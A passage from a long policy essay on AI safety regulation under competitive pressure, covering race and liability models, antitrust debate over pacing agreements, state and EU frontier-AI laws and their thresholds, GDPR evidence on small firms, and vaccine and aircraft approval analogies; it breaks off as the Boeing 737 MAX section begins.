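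Letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies and report on models before release could help slow a race, because firms that keep adjusting their level of safety can use the reports to check that a rival is holding back. Information about rivals made things worse in the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, but teams in that model chose their level of safety only once.

The difference between deciding once and deciding continually also explains why Gan finds that voluntary restraint fails, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it can work. Real companies do adjust, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. But their model has only two firms, and five or six would find it harder to watch each other. Their result also depends on a disaster that ruins both firms. If one company's search assistant gives a wrong dose of Tylenol, its rivals lose nothing and may gain customers. For errors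 like that, the shared hazard is close to zero, so the firms have no reason to hold back together unless a rule requires it.

### A search product built on another company's model

A rule also has to bind the right companies. One company often makes the AI model while another builds the product on top of it, as Microsoft did when it used OpenAI's technology in Bing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule that binds only the second company can make the product less safe.

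In their simplest model, the model maker first raises safety from zero to some level, at a cost equal to the square of that level. The company that builds the product can then raise safety further, at a cost equal to the square of the increase. Revenue equals the final level of safety, so safer products earn more. Suppose the product is a search assistant and the two companies split the revenue equally.

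Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, the assistant reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns a profit of 0.1875. Suppose the law requires the search company, but not the model maker, to make sure the assistant reaches at least 0.40. The model maker can now stop doing safety work, even though the assistant was already safer than the law requires, because the search company has to reach 0.40 anyway. The model maker's half of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it no longer has any costs, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.20. The search company does all the safety work, and its profit falls to 0.04.

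| Rule | Model maker's safety work | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Search company's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Search company must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Search company must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Model maker must reach 0.50 and search company 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one makes the assistant safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. In their own example, where the companies also bargain over the split, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

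A strict rule for the search company alone raises safety but leaves that company with no profit, because the model maker does just enough to keep it in business. With suitable rules for both companies, safety doubles and each earns a third more than it would with no rule. Promising each other to do more would not achieve this, because the search company moves last and would gain by doing less than it had promised. As in the release model, companies need a rule to keep a bargain they would otherwise break.

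The model maker also knows things that the search company does not. Microsoft's ethics experts said they could not find out what data OpenAI had used, and making Microsoft alone responsible for false answers would not have told them. Google makes both its model and its search engine, so it would bear the whole cost whichever company the rule named. The added pressure would fall on challengers that license another company's model.

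The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the search company cannot switch to another model maker, although in practice it could look for one that does more safety work. The second is that customers pay more for a safer product, which is plausible for accurate answers about medicines but much less so for a model's refusal to help with a biological weapon. If safety brought in no revenue, neither company would do any safety work without a rule, so a weak rule could not make matters worse.

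### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing, but not halting, the development of the most capable models until safety research could catch up. The first of his three steps is to give outside evaluators lasting access to a company's internal systems, much like an employee's, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. He also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits on their pace, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

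Employees of frontier AI companies had spoken up first. In July, 1,386 of them signed a statement that, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

Amodei needed a waiver because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. An agreement to develop AI more slowly may look like an agreement to produce less of any other product. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that customers sued on this ground in September, claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (SpaceXAI is another name for xAI). The claim may be hard to prove, because chief executives can praise the same essay without agreeing to do anything.

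Lawyers disagree about how a real agreement would fare. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, gives the main defence, that a restriction can be lawful if it is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. She also recalls that the European Union fined carmakers for colluding over exhaust-cleaning technology. That case shows that competitors can also use cooperation on a public good to do less for the public than they could. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and standard-setting. Courts weigh the benefits of such projects against the harm to competition instead of condemning them outright. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial for agreements about pace.

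Antitrust officials have mostly resisted an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad one. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*), meaning that the companies might be protecting themselves from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request "a ruse".

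These suspicions are reasonable, since a slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead. Gan finds that more competitors make the race more dangerous, with the chance of catastrophe rising from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four. A large company could easily use that finding to argue for keeping others out.

Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, thinks an exemption is unnecessary. According to Mondaq, he argued that AI companies can make their products safe without coordinating, and that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. He is probably right that the law lets companies share test methods or warnings of attacks. But his first claim conflicts with the argument about competitive pressure, because a company that waits alone to be careful may lose heavily to competitors that don't wait.

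Official guidance best covers the easier kind of cooperation, which is sharing information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, which they distinguished from information about prices, output or business plans. According to Mondaq, this is a good model for sharing warnings about AI, but it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, under the Biden administration, and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The comment period closed in May, and they had not issued a replacement when aicentral wrote *The “Safety” Cartel* some time later.

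The Justice Department has since reportedly considered updating its guidance. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said that any frontier AI company with a concern "would get a meeting". Companies can also use the department's business-review process, in which they describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it. A favourable answer would reassure them about a government challenge, but it would not stop customers from suing.

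Legal risk is therefore lowest for the kinds of cooperation that relieve the pressure least. Google and OpenAI could probably agree on how to test a chatbot for false medical answers. Agreeing that neither would release one before it passed would be much riskier, although that promise is what would let both wait. Sharing details of unreleased models to check each other's pace would be risky too, because those details reveal business plans. An independent evaluator that publishes its findings would be safer, and a company can give one access without consulting its rivals.

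A legal requirement avoids most of this difficulty. If the government forbids every company to release a system before it passes a test, the companies do not need an agreement among themselves. American antitrust law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a law, even when it would benefit them.

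## Whether the standard should bind small firms

A law requiring companies to test AI before release would have relieved the pressure on Google only if it had also applied to OpenAI, the company Google was worried about in November 2022. OpenAI then had a few hundred employees and very little revenue. If the law had exempted companies of that size, Google would have had to wait while OpenAI went after its customers. But if the law binds every company, some small ones will be unable to afford the tests, and Google may never face another challenger like OpenAI. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, equal safety limits also end undercutting but make entry harder.

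### The case that a standard protects incumbents

Much of the cost of meeting a standard is fixed. Testing whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon costs about the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion do. Suppose testing, paperwork and an outside auditor cost $20 million per model (an invented figure). That is about 0.005% of Alphabet's revenue in 2025, but half the revenue of a startup that earns $40 million. Delay is also more dangerous for the startup. If it has enough cash for twelve months and approval takes six, it has only six months left to find customers, while Google can fund itself from advertising for as long as the tests take.

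The public may also lose products that only a newcomer would sell. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) gives the example of AT&T, whose researchers invented the answering machine but which kept it off the market for fear that it would hurt the telephone business. Google's handling of LaMDA before ChatGPT looks rather similar. A standard that kept OpenAI out might have delayed public chatbots for years, and hardly anybody would have counted the delay against the standard, because people rarely miss a product they have never seen.

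Corrigan also warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers sell nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. If a safety rule drove out most developers, a fault in one remaining system would probably be in the others too, so the rule could make some failures worse.

The argument about fixed costs is weaker for the companies that train the most capable models, because they are rarely short of money. Large technology companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that small AI firms raised in 2023, according to *Big tech rivalry could be the key to competition in AI* (Meyers, 2024). A startup with such backing can pay for an audit. The cost would fall hardest on companies that have little money and build less capable models, which are also the companies Google is least likely to see as a threat.

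Critics find it suspicious that large AI companies have asked for regulation. Sam Altman proposed a new agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Illinois legislators in 2026 modelled a bill on the laws of California and New York "at the urging of industry lobbyists", who wanted a de facto national standard.

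But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a much stricter California bill in 2024. A company that wanted a law to keep out newcomers should have preferred the stricter one. Altman also told the senators that regulation should not slow down small startups. The simplest explanation is that large companies like rules they can meet without changing their release dates, and would rather follow one national set of rules than fifty state ones. Their support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that it harms competition, and may be better evidence that it will not delay any releases.

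### The fight over SB 1047

The stricter bill, SB 1047, came close to a pre-release requirement. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an auditor every year and keep the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

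The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, arguing that legal risk and vague duties would discourage founders. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes major lobbying campaigns by the technology industry and a short documentary about the bill. The objection on behalf of startups was weak because almost no startup could spend $100 million on training one model, and a company that can spend that much can afford to write a safety plan.

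Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a better objection. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for versions that other people made by cheaply retraining its model, even though it could not control what they did. Meta, which published its Llama models this way, said the bill would deter such releases. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a similar argument on behalf of universities and small companies. Meyers points out that startups can adapt a published model instead of paying to build their own. A duty that binds only Meta could therefore hurt hundreds of small companies if Meta stopped publishing its models.

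That is a real drawback, but it comes from taking the danger seriously. Users can often train away a published model's refusals, so a developer should hesitate before publishing a model that could help someone make a weapon. For other models, the bill's effect would have depended on how confidently the developer could rule out such abilities, and in 2024 nobody knew how a court would judge an "unreasonable" risk.

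Startups had complained that the bill would reach too far. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. One of his objections, in his veto message, was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best measurements of how a common rule affects small firms come from data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since May 2018, applies to companies of every size and allows large fines. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement began. These vendors supply services such as advertising, visitor statistics and social media buttons, and many collect personal data.

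One week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer vendors when serving visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Economists measure concentration with an index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. The index can rise this much even when the largest vendor also loses customers. Suppose one vendor serves 50 websites and ten others serve 5 each. The index is 0.5² + 10 × 0.05², or 0.275. If the large vendor then loses 3 websites and the small ones lose 12 between them, the total falls by 15% and the index rises by 18%, to about 0.326.

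In the study, most of the rise came from vendors that use personal data, and from the larger relative shares of Google's and Facebook's vendors. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, although an effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The law took effect across the EU on one day, so a comparison of before and after can't rule out every other cause, but it is hard to think of another reason for websites to drop 15% of their vendors that week. The later recovery is harder to interpret. Websites may have learned that small vendors were safe to use, or noticed that regulators were fining few people.

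*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect on newcomers. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left probably had few users. The drop in new apps matters more for competition, because nobody can predict which obscure app will succeed.

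Both studies support the objection to a rule that binds everybody. They are less relevant to a rule for only a dozen developers of very large models, who already have lawyers. However, the websites' behaviour suggests how a rule could harm firms it doesn't name. A website may be held responsible for a careless vendor, so it has a reason to choose a large vendor with a good legal department. A hospital choosing a chatbot might prefer Google's for the same reason. A safety standard that came with a certificate could reduce the large vendors' advantage, because an unknown company could then show the hospital that it had passed the same test as Google.

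### Sparing small firms without leaving a gap

Lawmakers can impose lighter duties on small firms, but a successful firm doesn't stay small for long. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. If a law measures a firm's size by the previous year's revenue, a firm that grows this quickly may keep its lighter duties for a year.

For harms that grow with the number of users, such as wrong doses of Tylenol, a threshold based on the number of users would work better. If one answer in a million is dangerous, a new search assistant that answers 100,000 questions a day would give a dangerous answer every ten days, while Google would give 8,500 a day. Exempting the new assistant would do the public little harm, and the assistant would take few customers from Google. If the law required it to pass the test before growing past a million users, no challenger could take a large part of the market with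 an untested product. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to close registration in the first week of December 2022 until ChatGPT passed, and Google would have had less reason to hurry.

This would be hard on the challenger, which would have to stop growing just as people became interested. It could avoid that by taking the test before it reached the limit. The rule also needs a clear way to count users when other companies build the assistant into their own products.

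A threshold based on the number of users does not suit biological weapons, because one user may be enough to cause the harm. For this risk, the standard should depend on what the model can do, regardless of who made it. Every developer could run a cheap automated test, and only those whose models showed worrying abilities would pay for laboratory studies and expert red-teaming. This addresses Newsom's complaint about small, specialised models. But the tests have to work, and somebody has to make thousands of developers run them honestly.

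Computing power is a much cruder measure of danger than ability, but a developer knows it before training begins and an outsider can estimate it. California's current law tells the state's technology department to consider both of these qualities when it recommends changes to the thresholds. A developer can measure a model's ability only after paying to train it, and a startup might reasonably want to know its legal duties before it spends the money.

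Shared testing would reduce the fixed costs. If tests of whether a model can help someone build weapons cost $10 million to develop and $100,000 to run (invented figures), ten companies that each develop their own will spend a total of $101 million. With one shared public set, they would spend $11 million. If the government paid for development, each company would pay only $100,000. The British government's AI Security Institute already tests some leading models before release. But a testing service can also become a barrier if small companies have to wait behind large ones like Google. It would need a deadline for returning results or a rule that guarantees newcomers a turn.

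### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Under Article 53, anyone who puts such a model on the European market must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

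The Act presumes that a model belongs in the second tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can argue that its model is less dangerous than the figure implies, and the European Commission can add a smaller model because of its abilities or its reach. The second tier's duties have no revenue threshold, so a startup that trains a very large model has the same ones as Google. Meyers credits the Act's designers with avoiding rules that would be disproportionately difficult for small AI firms. That is a fair description of the first tier, whose duties are mostly paperwork.

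No official has to approve a general-purpose model before release, but Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, under which they release a model only if they judge the remaining systemic risk acceptable. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. The code comes fairly close to a pre-release requirement, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and a company under pressure can set them loosely.

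The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines began a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% of its 2025 revenue is about $12 billion. A startup with €10 million in annual revenue could in principle be fined more than it earns in a year, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

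### California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later retraining by the developer (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

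A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and supported languages. Both must report serious incidents within 15 days. Only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation.

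The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that these companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that another law might then be needed. The law also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would widen access to computing power, but only if the state funds it.

SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. If a company's framework says it won't release a model before certain tests, releasing the model without them would break the law, which makes the promise stronger than a voluntary one. But the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI could keep its clause about adjusting its safeguards to a rival's.

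The definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangerous information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if they can find it outside AI models. This rules out one argument that companies use for relaxing safeguards. A developer can't claim that its model's help with a weapon falls outside the definition just because a rival's chatbot offers the same help.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. MultiState reports that it would have prohibited developers from releasing models they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the prohibition and has the same thresholds as California's law, but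 it has a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents (72 hours) and a higher maximum fine ($3 million for repeated violations).

Illinois added a requirement for annual audits by an outsider, which neither California nor New York has, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

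The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether a model is safe enough to release. An annual audit may also come months after a launch. The audit could still discourage decisions like the one Google made about Bard. If a company's framework required its reviewers to approve a model and managers released it without their approval, the auditor could find out and the public would probably hear about it.

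| Law | Who has the main safety duties | Can it stop an unsafe release? | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations; lighter duties below | No approval needed, but the Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
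| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | No | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | No | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

In December 2026, only the European and Californian laws are in force. New York and Illinois will forbid a large developer to offer a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts but nothing about the model's safety, so the requirement is not a safety licence. The penalty for not filing the statement is $1,000 a day.

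The other state fines are also too small to make a large company wait. Google's search business earned $1 million about every two minutes in 2025. In the example based on the model by Choi and colleagues, waiting was better only if the fine for an early release exceeded 11.6% of the profit from the whole market in one period. If that profit were just $1 billion, the fine would have to exceed $116 million. Bad publicity or a lawsuit over a false statement may worry a company more than the fine.

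None of the state laws covers a search assistant that gives a parent the wrong dose of Tylenol. Their definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by a largely unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. The laws leave each company to decide how many ordinary false answers to accept.

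### Which firms the thresholds would have bound

Which models these laws cover depends heavily on where lawmakers set the thresholds. The model behind the first ChatGPT, released in 2022, would probably have fallen below them. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it used to train that model, but its predecessor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10^23 operations. The states' threshold is more than 300 times as high. Even if the ChatGPT model took ten times as many operations as GPT-3, it would have been below both the American and the European thresholds.

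OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was reportedly about $28 million, so it would have failed the revenue test as well. Its revenue first passed $500 million in 2023, so even with a lower computing threshold, it would not have become a large developer until January 2024, thirteen months after it released ChatGPT. Counting affiliates' revenue would have changed this only if Microsoft had controlled OpenAI, but Microsoft was an investor without formal control.

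| Firm | EU AI Act | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Google now | Both tiers | All duties |
| OpenAI in November 2022 | First tier only | None |
| OpenAI now | Both tiers | All duties |
| Small search company using another firm's model | No duties for model providers | None |

Google does not publish training figures for its Gemini models, but the largest almost certainly exceed 10^26 operations. Google reported that LaMDA, the model behind Bard in early 2023, took about 3.6 × 10^23 operations, so the state laws would not have covered Bard either. The laws would have bound neither Google nor OpenAI, and the race would have gone on as it did. A threshold based on revenue alone would have been worse for Google, because it would have bound Google and exempted OpenAI.

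The European threshold would have covered GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group. OpenAI would therefore have had to test the model for systemic risks and reduce them before releasing it in March 2023, when the company's revenue was still small. A computing threshold covers a challenger like OpenAI if lawmakers set it near the amount of computing used to train the largest models of the day.

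A threshold based on computing power is hard to keep at the right level. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.6 × 10^24. From 2027, a California department will review the state's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

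The small search company escapes the duties because it hasn't trained a frontier model, and its size has little to do with it. Microsoft would have escaped them too for Bing's chatbot, despite its enormous revenue, because the chatbot used OpenAI's model. Placing the duties on the model maker avoids the problem that Laufer and colleagues found when a weak rule binds only the company that builds the final product. But the model maker may know little about how the search company uses its model, such as whether the assistant answers medical questions from reliable pages or from jokes on Reddit. In Europe the search company must at least tell people that they are dealing with AI. To prevent undercutting in search, a law would have to set a standard for the search product as well as the model.

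In practice, the laws reach firms across the country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer their models in those states as well as elsewhere. Technology companies nevertheless want Congress to replace state rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group, argued on a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent requirements are particularly expensive for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That may be true of state AI laws in general, but it is a poor argument against these three, which are nearly identical and place almost no duties on small businesses.

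No federal law has overridden state AI laws. The main attempts have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House in 2026, also applies only above 10^26 operations. As first written, it would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November to let stronger state laws survive. If Congress accepts that change, a large state could still forbid releases that fail a test, and developers would have to comply or give up their customers there.

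### Foreign firms and downloadable models

These laws can apply to a foreign challenger. The EU's Act covers anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and New York's covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. But collecting a fine is harder when the company has no office or bank account in the country. The stronger threat is to cut off access to its product, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025.

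The thresholds may exempt a foreign challenger anyway. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Corrigan writes that DeepSeek's products rivalled the performance of American ones and were more competitive on price. A company with an efficient method can therefore compete with Google while being exempt from most of the rules that Google must follow.

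Downloadable models are even harder to control. The state laws count publishing a model as deployment, so Meta would have to make its disclosures when it published a large one. After that, anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it. If a small search company in New York downloaded a Chinese model and offered it to the public, the state would have jurisdiction over the company, but its law would impose no duties on the company because it had not trained the model.

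For search, lawmakers could close much of this gap. Few people will install a large model on their own computers to look up a film or a dose of medicine. A rival that wants to take Google's customers needs servers, advertising and a place in the app stores, so regulators could find it and apply a rule covering anyone who offers a search assistant to more than a million people. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs none of these and can use a downloaded model in private. National rules can therefore do more to protect Google from being undercut than to protect the public from the most serious harm.

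## Approval rules under competitive pressure: vaccines and aircraft

No American or European AI law requires a company to get official approval before it releases a model, so evidence on how such a rule holds up under competitive pressure has to come from other industries. Makers of vaccines and aircraft have needed approval for decades. The rule held in 2020 despite unusually strong pressure to release Covid-19 vaccines early, but it failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people.

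### What vaccine makers had to show

In the United States, a company can't sell a vaccine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses it or authorizes it for emergency use. To authorize emergency use, the FDA need only find it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", that its benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. In its guidance *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (October 2020), the FDA asked for more because millions of healthy people would take the vaccines. A company needed clear evidence of safety and efficacy from at least one well-designed Phase 3 trial, a large final-stage trial in which some volunteers receive a placebo.

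The guidance also required a median follow-up of two months after the last dose, to reveal side effects that take weeks to appear. The FDA wanted at least five severe cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group, according to KUNC's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). It also wanted safety data on more than 3,000 people who had received the vaccine, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry backs clear FDA standards for COVID vaccine authorization* (2020). If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one case among 3,000 people.

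President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* reported that the requirement for two months of follow-up would probably rule that out. Pfizer's trial had begun in late July, and volunteers received a second dose about a month after the first. TribLive calculated that only those who enrolled in the first few days could have two months of follow-up by late October.

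The White House tried to stop the FDA from collecting the extra safety data, according to a congressional investigation described in The Hill's *House panel details Trump pressure on FDA for discredited COVID treatment, vaccines*. Stephen Hahn, then head of the FDA, told investigators that he "totally supported the science" behind the guidance, Stars and Stripes (2022) reported. The guidance appeared several weeks late. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) reports that the FDA had disclosed some of its advice hours earlier, in briefing papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. After that, blocking the guidance would have achieved little. Two unnamed officials told KUNC that nobody had blocked it.

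The companies had commercial reasons to hurry too, but they stood to lose less by coming second than in many races. By the end of August the US government had ordered 100 million doses each from Pfizer and Moderna, and no company could make enough for everyone. In terms of the model by Choi and colleagues, the first firm could expect to keep only a modest share of the market, so it had little to gain from releasing early.

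### Whether the rule or the pledge held companies back

On 8 September nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, promised to apply for approval only after a Phase 3 trial showed that their vaccine was safe and effective. Dyer's *Covid-19* describes this as a promise not to bow to political pressure. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vaccine CEOs issue safety pledge amid Trump’s quest for pre-election approval* (2020) points out that such a promise would usually be unremarkable.

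The FDA's rule, more than the pledge, probably made companies wait for two months of safety data. The pledge had no penalty and no minimum follow-up period for volunteers. Its text, in Health Policy Watch's *Nine Biopharma Companies Sign Pledge*, relies on guidance from regulators "such as FDA". If the White House had persuaded the FDA to accept one month of follow-up, a company could have applied with one month of data without breaking the pledge. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine was highly effective, but applied only on 20 November, once it had the two months of data. The pledge alone would arguably have let it apply eleven days sooner.

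The guidance was not formally binding either, but a company that ignored it would still have needed permission from the FDA, which wrote it. FDA slides show broad agreement among the agency's outside advisers that no vaccine should be permitted with less than the guidance asked for. Companies seem to have welcomed the clarity. Johnson & Johnson was apparently already planning for two months of follow-up, according to TribLive.

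The pledge could still have mattered if the FDA had given in, because a company that had publicly promised to wait would have been embarrassed to apply early. Companies also had reason to wait because they needed people to trust the vaccine enough to take it. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, called openness about the criteria "critical to building public confidence" in an FDA statement (2020). AstraZeneca paused its trials in the week of the pledge so that an independent committee could review one volunteer's illness, according to DCAT's *Nine Pharma CEOs Sign Pledge of Scientific Integrity for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020). AI companies have less reason to wait, since people rushed to try ChatGPT without any regulator's approval.

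The FDA had been less firm earlier that year. In late March it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted, as a treatment for Covid-19, then withdrew the authorization less than three months later. White House officials then pressed it to authorize the drug again, according to Axios' *House COVID panel documents Trump pressure campaign on FDA* (2022), although studies had found the drug ineffective and potentially dangerous. The FDA did not reauthorize it. By then the agency had trial results, whereas in March it had little more than the loose emergency test to apply. A regulator probably finds it easier to refuse a product that has missed a numerical standard.

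In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model when a pledge can work. Two teams race much as in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, with unsafe work again 1.5 times as fast. The teams are jointly better off working safely if the risk of losing everything through unsafe work is above 33% (1 − 1/1.5), but they tend to settle on safe work only if that risk is above 78% (1 − 1/4.5). Between those values, a pledge helps if somebody punishes teams that sign it and then break it. The punishment in the model slows those teams down, much as an FDA refusal would delay a drug company.

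Han and colleagues prefer this to punishing all unsafe work, because the teams gain from taking the risk when it is below 33%. But the model includes only the teams' own losses, not the public's.

### How the 737 MAX passed

Boeing and its European rival Airbus also need approval before they can sell an airliner. The two companies already shared the market, so Airbus was not a challenger, but it threatened to take an important customer from Boeing. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report by Democratic staff, describes what happened, drawing on an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

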